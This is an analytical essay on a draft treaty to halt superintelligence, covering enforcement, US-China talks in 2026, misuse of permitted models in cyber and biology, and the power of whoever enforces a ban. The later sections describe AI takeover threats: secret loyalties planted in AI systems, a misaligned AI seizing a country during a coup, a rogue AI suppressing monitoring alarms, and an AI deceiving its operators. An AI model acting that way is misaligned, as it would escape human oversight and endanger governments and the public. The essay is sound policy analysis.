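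Withdrawal is the other weak point of many arms treaties. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Under the draft, a departing country would lose its equipment for making advanced chips and its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find an earlier treaty that required as much. A government that has decided to build superintelligence would probably refuse to give these up, so they also describe stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either one permanently disable the other's chips. Alternatively, every new chip could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.

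### The price, and whether a cheaper plan would do

Scher and colleagues list five drawbacks of their own plan. It gives up benefits that more capable AI would have brought. It creates some opportunities for authoritarian government, although they think fewer than the present course does. The United States would lose its technological lead, secrets could leak through inspections, and companies and financial markets would suffer. They argue that the plan is worthwhile despite these drawbacks only because they consider a race to superintelligence far worse. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand might reject the treaty because of these drawbacks alone.

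The drafters compare the treaty with several other plans. Governments could license and regulate AI companies, help defenders get powerful AI before attackers do, build superintelligence together in a single international project, or let one country race ahead while it slows the others down. The drafters respond to all of these that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align a superintelligence. A joint project would remove the pressure to hurry, but it would still have to stop if its scientists did not know how to proceed safely.

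People cope with most dangerous inventions by adapting to them, and AI could strengthen defences by helping to repair vulnerable software or detect new diseases. But the drafters expect some new weapons, possibly including biological ones, to be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a time. The drafters think a halt would also reduce these dangers, along with mass unemployment, so people who don't worry about misaligned AI might still support it.

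Others hope that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies were much more careful than they are now. They doubt that the first AIs able to help would be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. They also doubt that anyone could be confident such AIs were really helping. Anyone who agrees with Christiano that checking research is much easier than doing it will find this last doubt less persuasive, because they would expect people to be able to tell good alignment research from bad even when it came from an AI they didn't fully trust.

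Other critics might complain that the treaty is too lenient. It leaves an enormous number of working AI chips in place, so a country that decided to break the treaty could start a forbidden training run at once. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else time to react. That estimate is about twice the delay roughly calculated in the previous section for destroying both, but it assumes that other countries keep watching and do not rebuild as well. The drafters decided that the longer warning was not clearly worth losing every useful service that runs on the chips. They are optimistic that inspections would be enough if governments were determined to act on the findings.

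They believe the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it soon, but that new methods could later make it inadequate. For example, companies had already begun to improve their models by letting them do more computation while answering a question, which a limit on training doesn't address.

### Where the politics stand in 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments did announce an official dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a goal the two governments can share without either slowing down.

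They went a little further in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits and have a channel for communicating about incidents. The American name for the talks is the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, but it suggests a more ambitious agenda than they have, because "super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons. Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, whereas the draft treaty would give most of the authority to the two powers.

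The incident channel would deal with events such as an AI agent breaking into another country's computers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the countries allow at present. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Each side therefore has a reason to keep going, while a treaty would require both to stop.

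In November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". He did not mention a limit on training.

This is an early step in the six stages that Scher and colleagues suggest for reaching their treaty. They say governments could set up hotlines immediately, and they place secure channels between senior officials in the second stage. In that stage, the two countries would also notify each other before major training runs and exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems and data centres. Negotiations over a limit on training come in the third stage, and the treaty itself in the fourth.

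The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never came, because governments that know where the chips are could act faster if an accident changed their minds about a halt. But companies can keep training larger models and researchers can keep improving their algorithms while diplomats work through the stages. If governments took three years to reach the fourth stage, algorithms improving at even the slowest rate in the table would have cut the computation needed for a dangerous AI by a factor of 27. To keep the margin they started with, governments would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²², which would make more of today's ordinary research illegal.

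## Misuse of the AI that the ban permits

Some of the AI models that the draft treaty would leave in use can already attack computer networks or help with research that could lead to a biological weapon. An enforcer whose only task is to stop rival AGI has no duty to do anything about either.

A person who wants to do harm could use an AI that exists when the ban starts, a more capable one built later, or no advanced AI at all. Whoever mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001 killed five people without advanced AI.

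| What somebody misuses | Effect of disabling every advanced chip | Effect of the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable than any that exists when the ban starts | Stops it until people replace the chips | Stops it while the limits hold |
| AI that already exists | Stops much of it, but small models still run on ordinary computers | Leaves it possible |
| No advanced AI | Leaves it possible | Leaves it possible |

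A narrow mandate covers only the misuse in the top row. Destroying the chips would prevent a lot of misuse of existing AI, but only as a side effect. Under the treaty, criminals would keep the same models as everyone else. How serious that is depends on what people can do with the models of 2026.

### Attacks on computers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network and divided a complete takeover of it into 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

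A month later, a newer version took over the same network in six of ten attempts, according to an AISI report quoted by the journalist Kumail Shah in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed.

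AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra was the first model it had classed as "Critical" under its safety policy. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

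Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it made another test from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

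OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" and decided that Astra met it. A company could try to impress customers by exaggerating its model's abilities, but OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, which makes exaggeration less likely. Breaking into a browser in a test is still easier than attacking an organisation whose staff are watching for intruders.

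Most customers don't get those abilities. When OpenAI tested ways to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, though OpenAI's separate monitoring might catch some of those. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, so it would already be in wide use if a ban started now.

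### Help with biological weapons

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out that nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus.

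The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters switched off. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

AI might have helped more than these figures suggest. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% of people to finish with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On one core task, growing human cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore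 have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. The models are now more than a year old, and a more practised user might have got better answers from them. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, and participants did the steps separately without having to combine them into one project. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

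Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

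A newer analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that the models were partly responsible for the laboratory result. It draws on the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task required people to choose the right materials and method before starting the practical work. Of the 56 people with AI who had chosen the right materials according to the original records, only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve went on to succeed, so the success rate for the practical part could have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The lower figure had made inexperience with practical work look like the main obstacle.

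Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI often gave bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Another trial would be needed to learn how much better novices would do with the newer models. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) already warn that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on inexperience to protect them.

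Anthropic's own tests involved people with more training. The company treats Mythos 5, its most capable model in June 2026, as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It doesn't think the model can replace the rare experts who could develop a new one, but its *System Card* (2026) calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

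In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each paired with a specialist in AI and spent 16 hours using Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, but two of the three teams without such a biologist beat every team that had one. The graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. However, there were only six teams, no comparison team went without the model, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. In another trial, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and all five plans had critical gaps.

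For now, trained people may be a greater danger than beginners. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains how AI agents can do some biological design work on their own and let experts test far more designs than before. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, says AI used in this way amplifies existing expertise and doesn't remove the need for it.

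The known cases fit this pattern but are weak evidence for it. In September Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had tried to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发 专家：知识门槛正在降低*, the company closed their accounts. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the researchers may have meant no harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own.

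### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor customers, refuse requests and close accounts because people use their best models through the companies' own systems. They would have no such control over an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download. The developer can't take the model back after releasing it, and people can run it privately and remove its refusals with a little further training, far less than the treaty's limit.

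Scher and colleagues estimate that training two well-known open-weight models took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ for new training runs. Both would be easy to keep running during a ban. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single chip with as much memory as an H100. DeepSeek-R1 needs several, but would fit on the 16 that anyone could keep without inspection.

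The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is hard to measure. Epoch AI put it at about a year in November 2024, and at about three months on average in October 2025. Those figures describe general ability, and the gap could differ between fields such as coding and biology. If these estimates are a fair guide, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between July 2026 and April 2027. In that case, a ban that started in 2028 would be too late to keep similar abilities out of public hands.

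An early ban would prevent new training from closing the gap, but theft could still close it. Anthropic admits that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's files. Even a small yearly risk of theft adds up over a long ban. If there were a 2% chance each year that somebody stole and published a dangerous model, the chance of it happening within 30 years would be about 45%.

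### Whether people could live with the misuse that remains

Defenders of a narrow mandate can accept all of this. Scher and colleagues think humanity can probably survive misuse. If they are right, people could rebuild afterwards, but they would get no second chance against a superintelligence. An enforcer with limited time and authority should therefore deal with the irreversible danger first.

A halt would also give people time to improve their defences. During a race, a company may fix the flaws that this year's model can find, and then next year's model finds others. If nobody can train next year's model, the fixes last longer, and defenders can use today's models to look for more flaws. This is a good argument about software, but it works less well for biology, because governments can't fix weaknesses in the human body the way companies fix flaws in software.

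Governments can act against biological weapons without adding them to the AGI enforcer's mandate. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* lists a report that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, partly to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The research organisation RAND wants several layers of protection, including restrictions on access to AI and checks on who buys the ingredients of a weapon, because no single safeguard is enough.

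Critics can reply that a pathogen might be an existential risk too. Scher and colleagues give no argument for their view that humanity would probably survive misuse, and that view is hard to reconcile with their own doubts about defending against biological weapons. If the chance of a pathogen ending civilisation were one in a thousand each year, the risk over a fifty-year ban would be about 5%, half the 10% risk from AI that the drafters call unacceptable. Some of that danger would exist without AI, so the critics' case against the treaty is strongest if the models it permits make such an attack much more likely.

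Even a catastrophe that did not end civilisation could wreck the ban and leave the survivors without its protection against superintelligence. The treaty depends on inspectors, working governments and some trust between the United States and China. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people, or a cyberattack that each government blamed on the other, could destroy all three.

The critics also complain that the later a ban starts, the more dangerous the models it leaves in use. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports. At those rates, waiting another year would multiply these capabilities by about three to six. The newest models have since beaten the faster trend, although AISI doesn't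 know whether this was a one-time jump.

The drafters' reason for not waiting also applies to misuse. Once somebody has trained an AI that people could use to cause a catastrophe, governments will have to control its use as well as new training, so a ban can be narrow only if it begins before anyone trains such an AI. They made this point in 2025, before OpenAI called a model "Critical" and Anthropic became unsure whether Mythos 5 could replace the rarest experts.

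### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Nobody can safely test whether an engineered pathogen could end civilisation, so people must judge that from history and theory, but they can measure how much AI helps an attacker. A new laboratory trial could use current models and include people with some training as well as beginners. It would need to be much larger, because reliably detecting a doubling from a success rate of 6.6% would take roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If AI still made little difference, the defenders could more easily leave biology to ordinary law.

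Governments could also check whether ordinary law works, for example by having investigators place suspicious orders for DNA and counting how many suppliers refuse. A few careless suppliers might be enough to defeat the rules, so it would be more informative to test whether a determined buyer eventually succeeds than to measure the average refusal rate.

It is also uncertain whether a halt in training would stop misuse from growing. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview kept making progress as it used more computation, up to the maximum the testers allowed. People also learn to ask better questions and build better tools around the same model. Specialised biology models may improve too, because they can be small. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design viruses that infect bacteria. Estimating roughly from size and training data, Evo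 1 took about 10²² FLOP to train, where supervision under the treaty would begin, and Evo 2 took about 2 × 10²⁴, twice the treaty's limit. Both are already public, and inspectors looking for progress towards superintelligence might see no reason to stop another model like Evo 1.

Testers could measure this growth before any ban by keeping one old model unchanged and testing it every year with the latest tools and the most skilled users. If its scores levelled off, the defenders would be right that a halt contains the problem. If they kept rising, stopping rival projects would not be enough, and somebody would also have to police the use of existing AI for as long as the ban lasted.

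## Who enforces the ban, and the power this gives them

Whoever enforces the ban could misuse AI, just as terrorists and criminals could. The rule lets one actor build AGI and puts no limit on what that actor does with it. A company that shut down every rival project could then use its AGI to manipulate the stock market, blackmail a president or decide an election, which would break other laws but not the ban.

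The ban also makes the exemption more valuable. If five companies had AGI and one of them tried to take over a government, the other four could help that government defend itself. An enforcer that shuts down the other four removes four chances of a fatal accident, but it also removes the people best able to resist the enforcer. This risk is greatest when the enforcer needs a powerful AGI to do its job, as it would if it had to destroy all the world's chips. The draft treaty gives its leading members no such AI, but it lets them change the rules about who may build one.

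### Critch's case against planning to act alone

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch considers an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down all other projects by force. Most of his objections concern the years before it acts. It has to recruit people who will accept, or at least tolerate, strong hostility towards the rest of the world. He predicts that they will find it hard to cooperate with other organisations, which will stop supporting them. They will also begin to distrust each other. As the team grows and people leave for other jobs, its members will have less sense of who "we" are, and a new employee who questions the plan may seem likely to betray it. If the team obtains a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or prepare a defence.

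Competitors will hear about the plan, for instance from employees who change jobs. They will fear for their property and their lives, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure people nearby. Each company then has a stronger reason to reach AGI first, and to take safety risks to do so. A plan to stop reckless projects could therefore make all projects more reckless, including the one with the plan.

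In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would find it unnerving to employ people willing to break property laws and cross borders for the greater good. An employee with a different idea of the greater good might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb at Los Alamos, similarly passed details of it to the Soviet Union because of his political convictions.

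Critch had no AGI company to test these predictions on. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. But the prediction about racing is easy to believe, because companies that already compete for money would be unlikely to slow down if they learned that one of them meant to destroy the others' computers.

Critch also examines the reasoning behind such plans. The argument is that AGI could cause extinction, and another project will probably build an unsafe one if the first group allows the others to continue, so the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch agrees with both premises, except that he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". The change matters because the conclusion follows only if nobody but the group can do anything about the other projects.

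Critch thinks other people could act, because a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they can help regulate the whole industry. For example, a company whose AI could break into a power grid might show this to several governments instead of saving the technique for an attack on its rivals. Critch doesn't want to leave everything to governments and expects companies to contribute advice and infrastructure, but he sees no need for one company to do all the work and make all the decisions.

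He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or a country that is building one irresponsibly. His example is a non-nuclear device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. It would do less damage than bombs or mass brainwashing. But he objects to AGI companies being the ones that plan to build it. A company that let its AGI plan or carry out such an attack would also be relying on an AI that might be deceiving it.

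Most people already accept this kind of distinction. They let firefighters break down doors, but would be alarmed if a property developer trained his own staff to do it. Still, giving the tools to a public body would not remove the fear that Critch describes. If the Pentagon could switch off any data centre in China, the Chinese government would be at least as frightened as one company is of another, and it might race harder. His argument favours an institution that the people it polices have some reason to trust, and many governments would not qualify either.

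### Whether acting together has any chance

The John who disputed this with Critch is evidently the alignment researcher John Wentworth, whom Critch cites in his next post. Wentworth complains that Critch lists the disadvantages of acting alone but never compares its chances of success with those of acting together. To make his case, Critch would have to show either that a lone project is not much more likely to succeed than the major governments, or that its success would be so bad that people should accept a much higher risk of extinction to avoid it. Wentworth assumes that most critics mean the first.

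He estimates, without deriving the figure from anything, that aiming to act alone raises the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", which means a factor of at least 100. Since no chance can be higher than 100%, this gives joint action a chance of at most 1%. If a lone project had a 10% chance, governments acting together would have at most 0.1%.

Wentworth offers as evidence gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more infectious or more deadly. Despite plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulation, the world has not banned it. Wentworth thinks a ban on dangerous AI would be harder, because everyone knows what a plague looks like, while the worst problems in AI are hard to notice. AI also promises enormous profits, unlike gain-of-function research.

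One reader replied that governments might take AI more seriously than a new virus, because a virus mainly endangers individuals, while an AI that could overthrow a government endangers the state. Another reader doubted the contrast, since COVID-19 had put great strain on the politics and economies of both the United States and China. A third thought that a campaign against gain-of-function research could be useful practice for banning dangerous AI, since the stakes would be lower. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI might turn the industry against all regulation, or lead one political party to oppose whatever the other supports.

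A commenter who is apparently Yudkowsky called Critch's plan for emergency tools in public hands "obviously impossible in real life". He offered to change how he talks about pivotal acts if Critch made it happen, and suggested that Critch first get gain-of-function research banned, since that should be far easier. The American government, which had stopped funding some of this research from 2014 to 2017, ordered another pause in May 2025. These pauses show that a government can act on the danger, but they fall far short of a worldwide ban.

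Even if Wentworth is right about the odds, they cover only whether a project can carry out the act, and a project that succeeds could then rule the world. Anyone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction has a reason to accept worse odds in return for better enforcers. But few people would accept a 99% chance of extinction, so the dispute depends on whether governments really are that unlikely to succeed.

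Another critic compared a pivotal act to secretly releasing a harmless virus that makes people want to ban gain-of-function research. Wentworth preferred to imagine a virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. If it worked as advertised, he thinks releasing it would obviously be right, because people would die during the decade or more that official approval would take. He sometimes advises people to think of themselves as villains, because fictional heroes do stupid things to seem good. His example is appealing partly because whoever releases the virus gains no power over anybody, whereas an enforcer who used an AGI to stop rival projects would still have the AGI afterward.

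Another commenter takes a position between the two, arguing that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a good person who happens to end up with an AI capable of one should use it. By then, other projects are probably close behind, and regulation has evidently failed, since it didn't stop this one. The commenter doesn't think this norm would make the race worse, because bad people would act anyway and good people shouldn't mind which good team gets there first. The team would still have to compare the risk that its own AI is misaligned with the risk that somebody else builds a misaligned one while the team waits. The commenter asks whether there is any reason to expect teams to be biased in making this comparison.

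The team would be judging its own work and character, and a favourable verdict would give it control of the world. Critch's prediction that people will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" describes the same bias. Competitors would also learn of a norm that every well-meaning company shared, and a rival that expects to lose its computers will not care much whether the winner planned to take them or came across the opportunity by chance. That opportunity may also be less remote than it sounds. Someone replied that an AI might need only a month to find flaws in common software and produce something like the next Stuxnet.

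### Many hands, and who gives the order

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. In his example, an "AI immune system", the internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed the emitters, built them and installed them in different countries.

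He admits that the example needs much more detail and asks readers to assume that the network would be enough. He thinks a process would be safer because it can happen piece by piece instead of changing the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier in one respect, because nobody would alarm others by planning to transform the world alone or have to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains.

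Yudkowsky answered by asking about "the world global dictatorship running the electromagnetic pulse emitters". He asked how it would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether it would send drones to kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He also asked who would control the drones and whether anyone could be sure that the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he argued that Critch's plan seemed less frightening only because it was vaguer. Another participant agreed that frankness was needed, and thought humanity is in danger largely because people worry too much about which opinions are acceptable to say what they really think.

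Other readers filled in some missing details that made the plan more alarming. One believed that an emitter of this kind would still need a chemical explosive, so the network would really be launching missiles at suspicious-looking buildings, and every false alarm would lead to an attack. The same reader asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia.

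Somebody might also hack the network. One reader argued that a simple machine can be practically impossible to hack if it runs fixed code and accepts very few inputs. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI could not be so simple, because it would have to process complicated information from the outside world and its operators would have to keep updating it. A rogue AI might suppress the alarm until it had moved somewhere the emitters couldn't reach. A person who broke in could use the emitters for another purpose, and would have the enforcer's power without having gone through any process.

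"Dictatorship" may be the wrong word, since countries sometimes enforce a worldwide ban without one. They used national laws and trade restrictions to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Emissions of one banned chemical began to rise again after 2012, but scientists didn't report it until 2018 and took another year to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell, and the ozone layer kept recovering. That process worked because a delay of several years was tolerable, but people who support a ban on AGI generally think violations of it would have to be stopped sooner.

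Critch leaves open who may fire an emitter across a border. If each country controls only the emitters on its own territory, nobody rules the world, but nobody can stop a government that wants to build a dangerous AI. If a council or a majority of countries can fire on any territory, the network covers everyone, and whoever controls those votes has power over everyone. Having many builders makes it harder for one company to take over the network, but it doesn't determine who can order an emitter to fire.

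### How a small group could keep the power

Even the most brutal dictators have needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out policies, and millions of people to go to work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone with access to training could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which might spread to later systems if AI helps build them. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

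A narrow mandate is meant to give the enforcer exclusive access. This need not be a sign of bad intentions, but the enforcer starts with an advantage that other conspirators would have to work for.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes what would be lost if AI took over the work of police, intelligence services and armies. A government can't mistreat its security forces too badly, or the people they come from, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. An automated unit might not refuse such an order. AI could also help a government watch far more people and predict protests early enough to prevent them.

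*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that one country, one company or even one person could end up with almost all the world's power. People could take over automated armies by political manoeuvring, by hacking, or through back doors and instructions that insiders had hidden in the software. Countries or companies with a temporary lead could also make it permanent without violence, for example by filing huge numbers of patents or shaping national and international regulations in their favour. A ban on AGI is one such regulation, so a leading company that supported it would be protecting its own position, even if it had good reasons for its support.

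A coup could start inside an ordinary company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the company's next AI system before anybody outside has seen it. Without proper oversight, they could gradually start using it for their own ends. A traditional coup takes many conspirators, any of whom might talk, but this one would need only a handful of people and the AI. Outsiders who stole the system could do the same.

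Someone who seized power in this way might not keep it. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that if an AI took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, that would at least be evidence that alignment was working. But the attempt would give a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take the country for itself. The conspirators would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it. An enforcer that abuses its exemption may therefore cause the disaster the ban was supposed to prevent.

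Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers prohibit their AI from helping with coups, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several independent groups. Sharing access can be compatible with a rule that only one actor may have AGI. A legislature, the courts and outside auditors could use the enforcer's AI with their own accounts and records, so nobody would have to build a second one. They would need to be sure that it served them as faithfully as it served its owner.

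### If a government seizes the project

A company may not remain the enforcer for long. One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* is surprised that so few people question whether a pivotal act is feasible, because a company that revealed its AGI would "immediately get seized by the nearest state power". The commenter doesn't think threatening rivals would work either, because states don't generally negotiate with terrorists, and a company that made such threats could expect a police search or, depending on where it was, a missile strike.

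MIRI's requirement of trustworthy command, which would keep managers from interfering with the technical leaders, does little about this. It protects the project from a chairman who wants to launch too soon, but not from soldiers, who could seize it without the board's permission. It also doesn't protect anyone else from the technical leaders, who might understand the danger perfectly and still want to rule. If managers can't interfere, fewer people are able to stop them.

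If a government seized the company's AGI, an AI that does what its operators tell it would presumably obey the government too. The company could design the AI to refuse anyone else's orders, but that would make the company, or the AI, stronger than an elected government. It could delete the AI as the soldiers arrived, but then it would lose its means of enforcing the ban, and other projects would be only months behind. Nobody has proposed a good solution, and the best available one may be for the company and the government to agree on terms long before either has an AGI.

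Seizure would not always be a disaster, because an elected government answers to voters and courts, while a company's founder may answer to nobody. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so, and he gave the mills back. Truman could not have used steel mills to resist the court order, but a president who seized an AGI could use it in place of the officials, police and soldiers who would normally make him obey.

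### Three possible enforcers

The table compares a company and a state that each have the only AGI with the council that would run the draft treaty.

| Enforcer | What the exemption would let it do | Who could stop it | When they would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with the only AGI | Improve its AI, disable other people's hardware, dominate markets and help a faction take over a government | Its own staff, and the government of the country where it operates | If the AI can replace the staff and protect the company |
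| State with the only AGI | All of this, and also automate its police and army and coerce other countries | Courts, voters, soldiers who refuse orders, and countries with nuclear weapons | If the AI replaces the soldiers or protects the state from retaliation |
| Council of the United States and China | Change the limits, allow exceptions, and deny AI chips to countries outside the treaty | Each of the two governments, and the institutions within each country | If the two agree with each other, or one becomes able to win alone |

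At first the company is the easiest of the three to stop, because it has no army and its employees can resign or talk to journalists. This weakness would also pressure it to make itself safe from the government as soon as it could. It would then have fewer legal restraints than either of the others, since no constitution sets out what a company may do with the power of a state.

A single state might be restrained at home, but other countries would have no vote in it. They would have to trust a government that kept for itself what it forbade them, and history suggests they would be reluctant to. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control atomic energy, and promised to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, rejected the plan, and tested its own bomb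 in 1949. An American AGI that could prevent China from catching up would solve the enforcement problem, but China would have a strong reason to attack before the AGI was ready.

The treaty's council depends on rivalry between its two members. Both must agree before the council can act, and either can veto a decision of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. The head of that body serves a four-year term, renewable once, but the council can remove them at any time. In an emergency the head can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. These are sensible precautions against an official who oversteps their authority.

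The treaty has far fewer precautions against the council itself. Other countries can suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but the council doesn't have to adopt their proposals. The two governments could even amend the ban on superintelligence and build one together. A country that left the treaty in protest would lose its large chip clusters and the right to own or operate any others. Because the council acts only by agreement, it apparently couldn't even find that one of the two governments had misused the right to attack forbidden projects unless that government consented.

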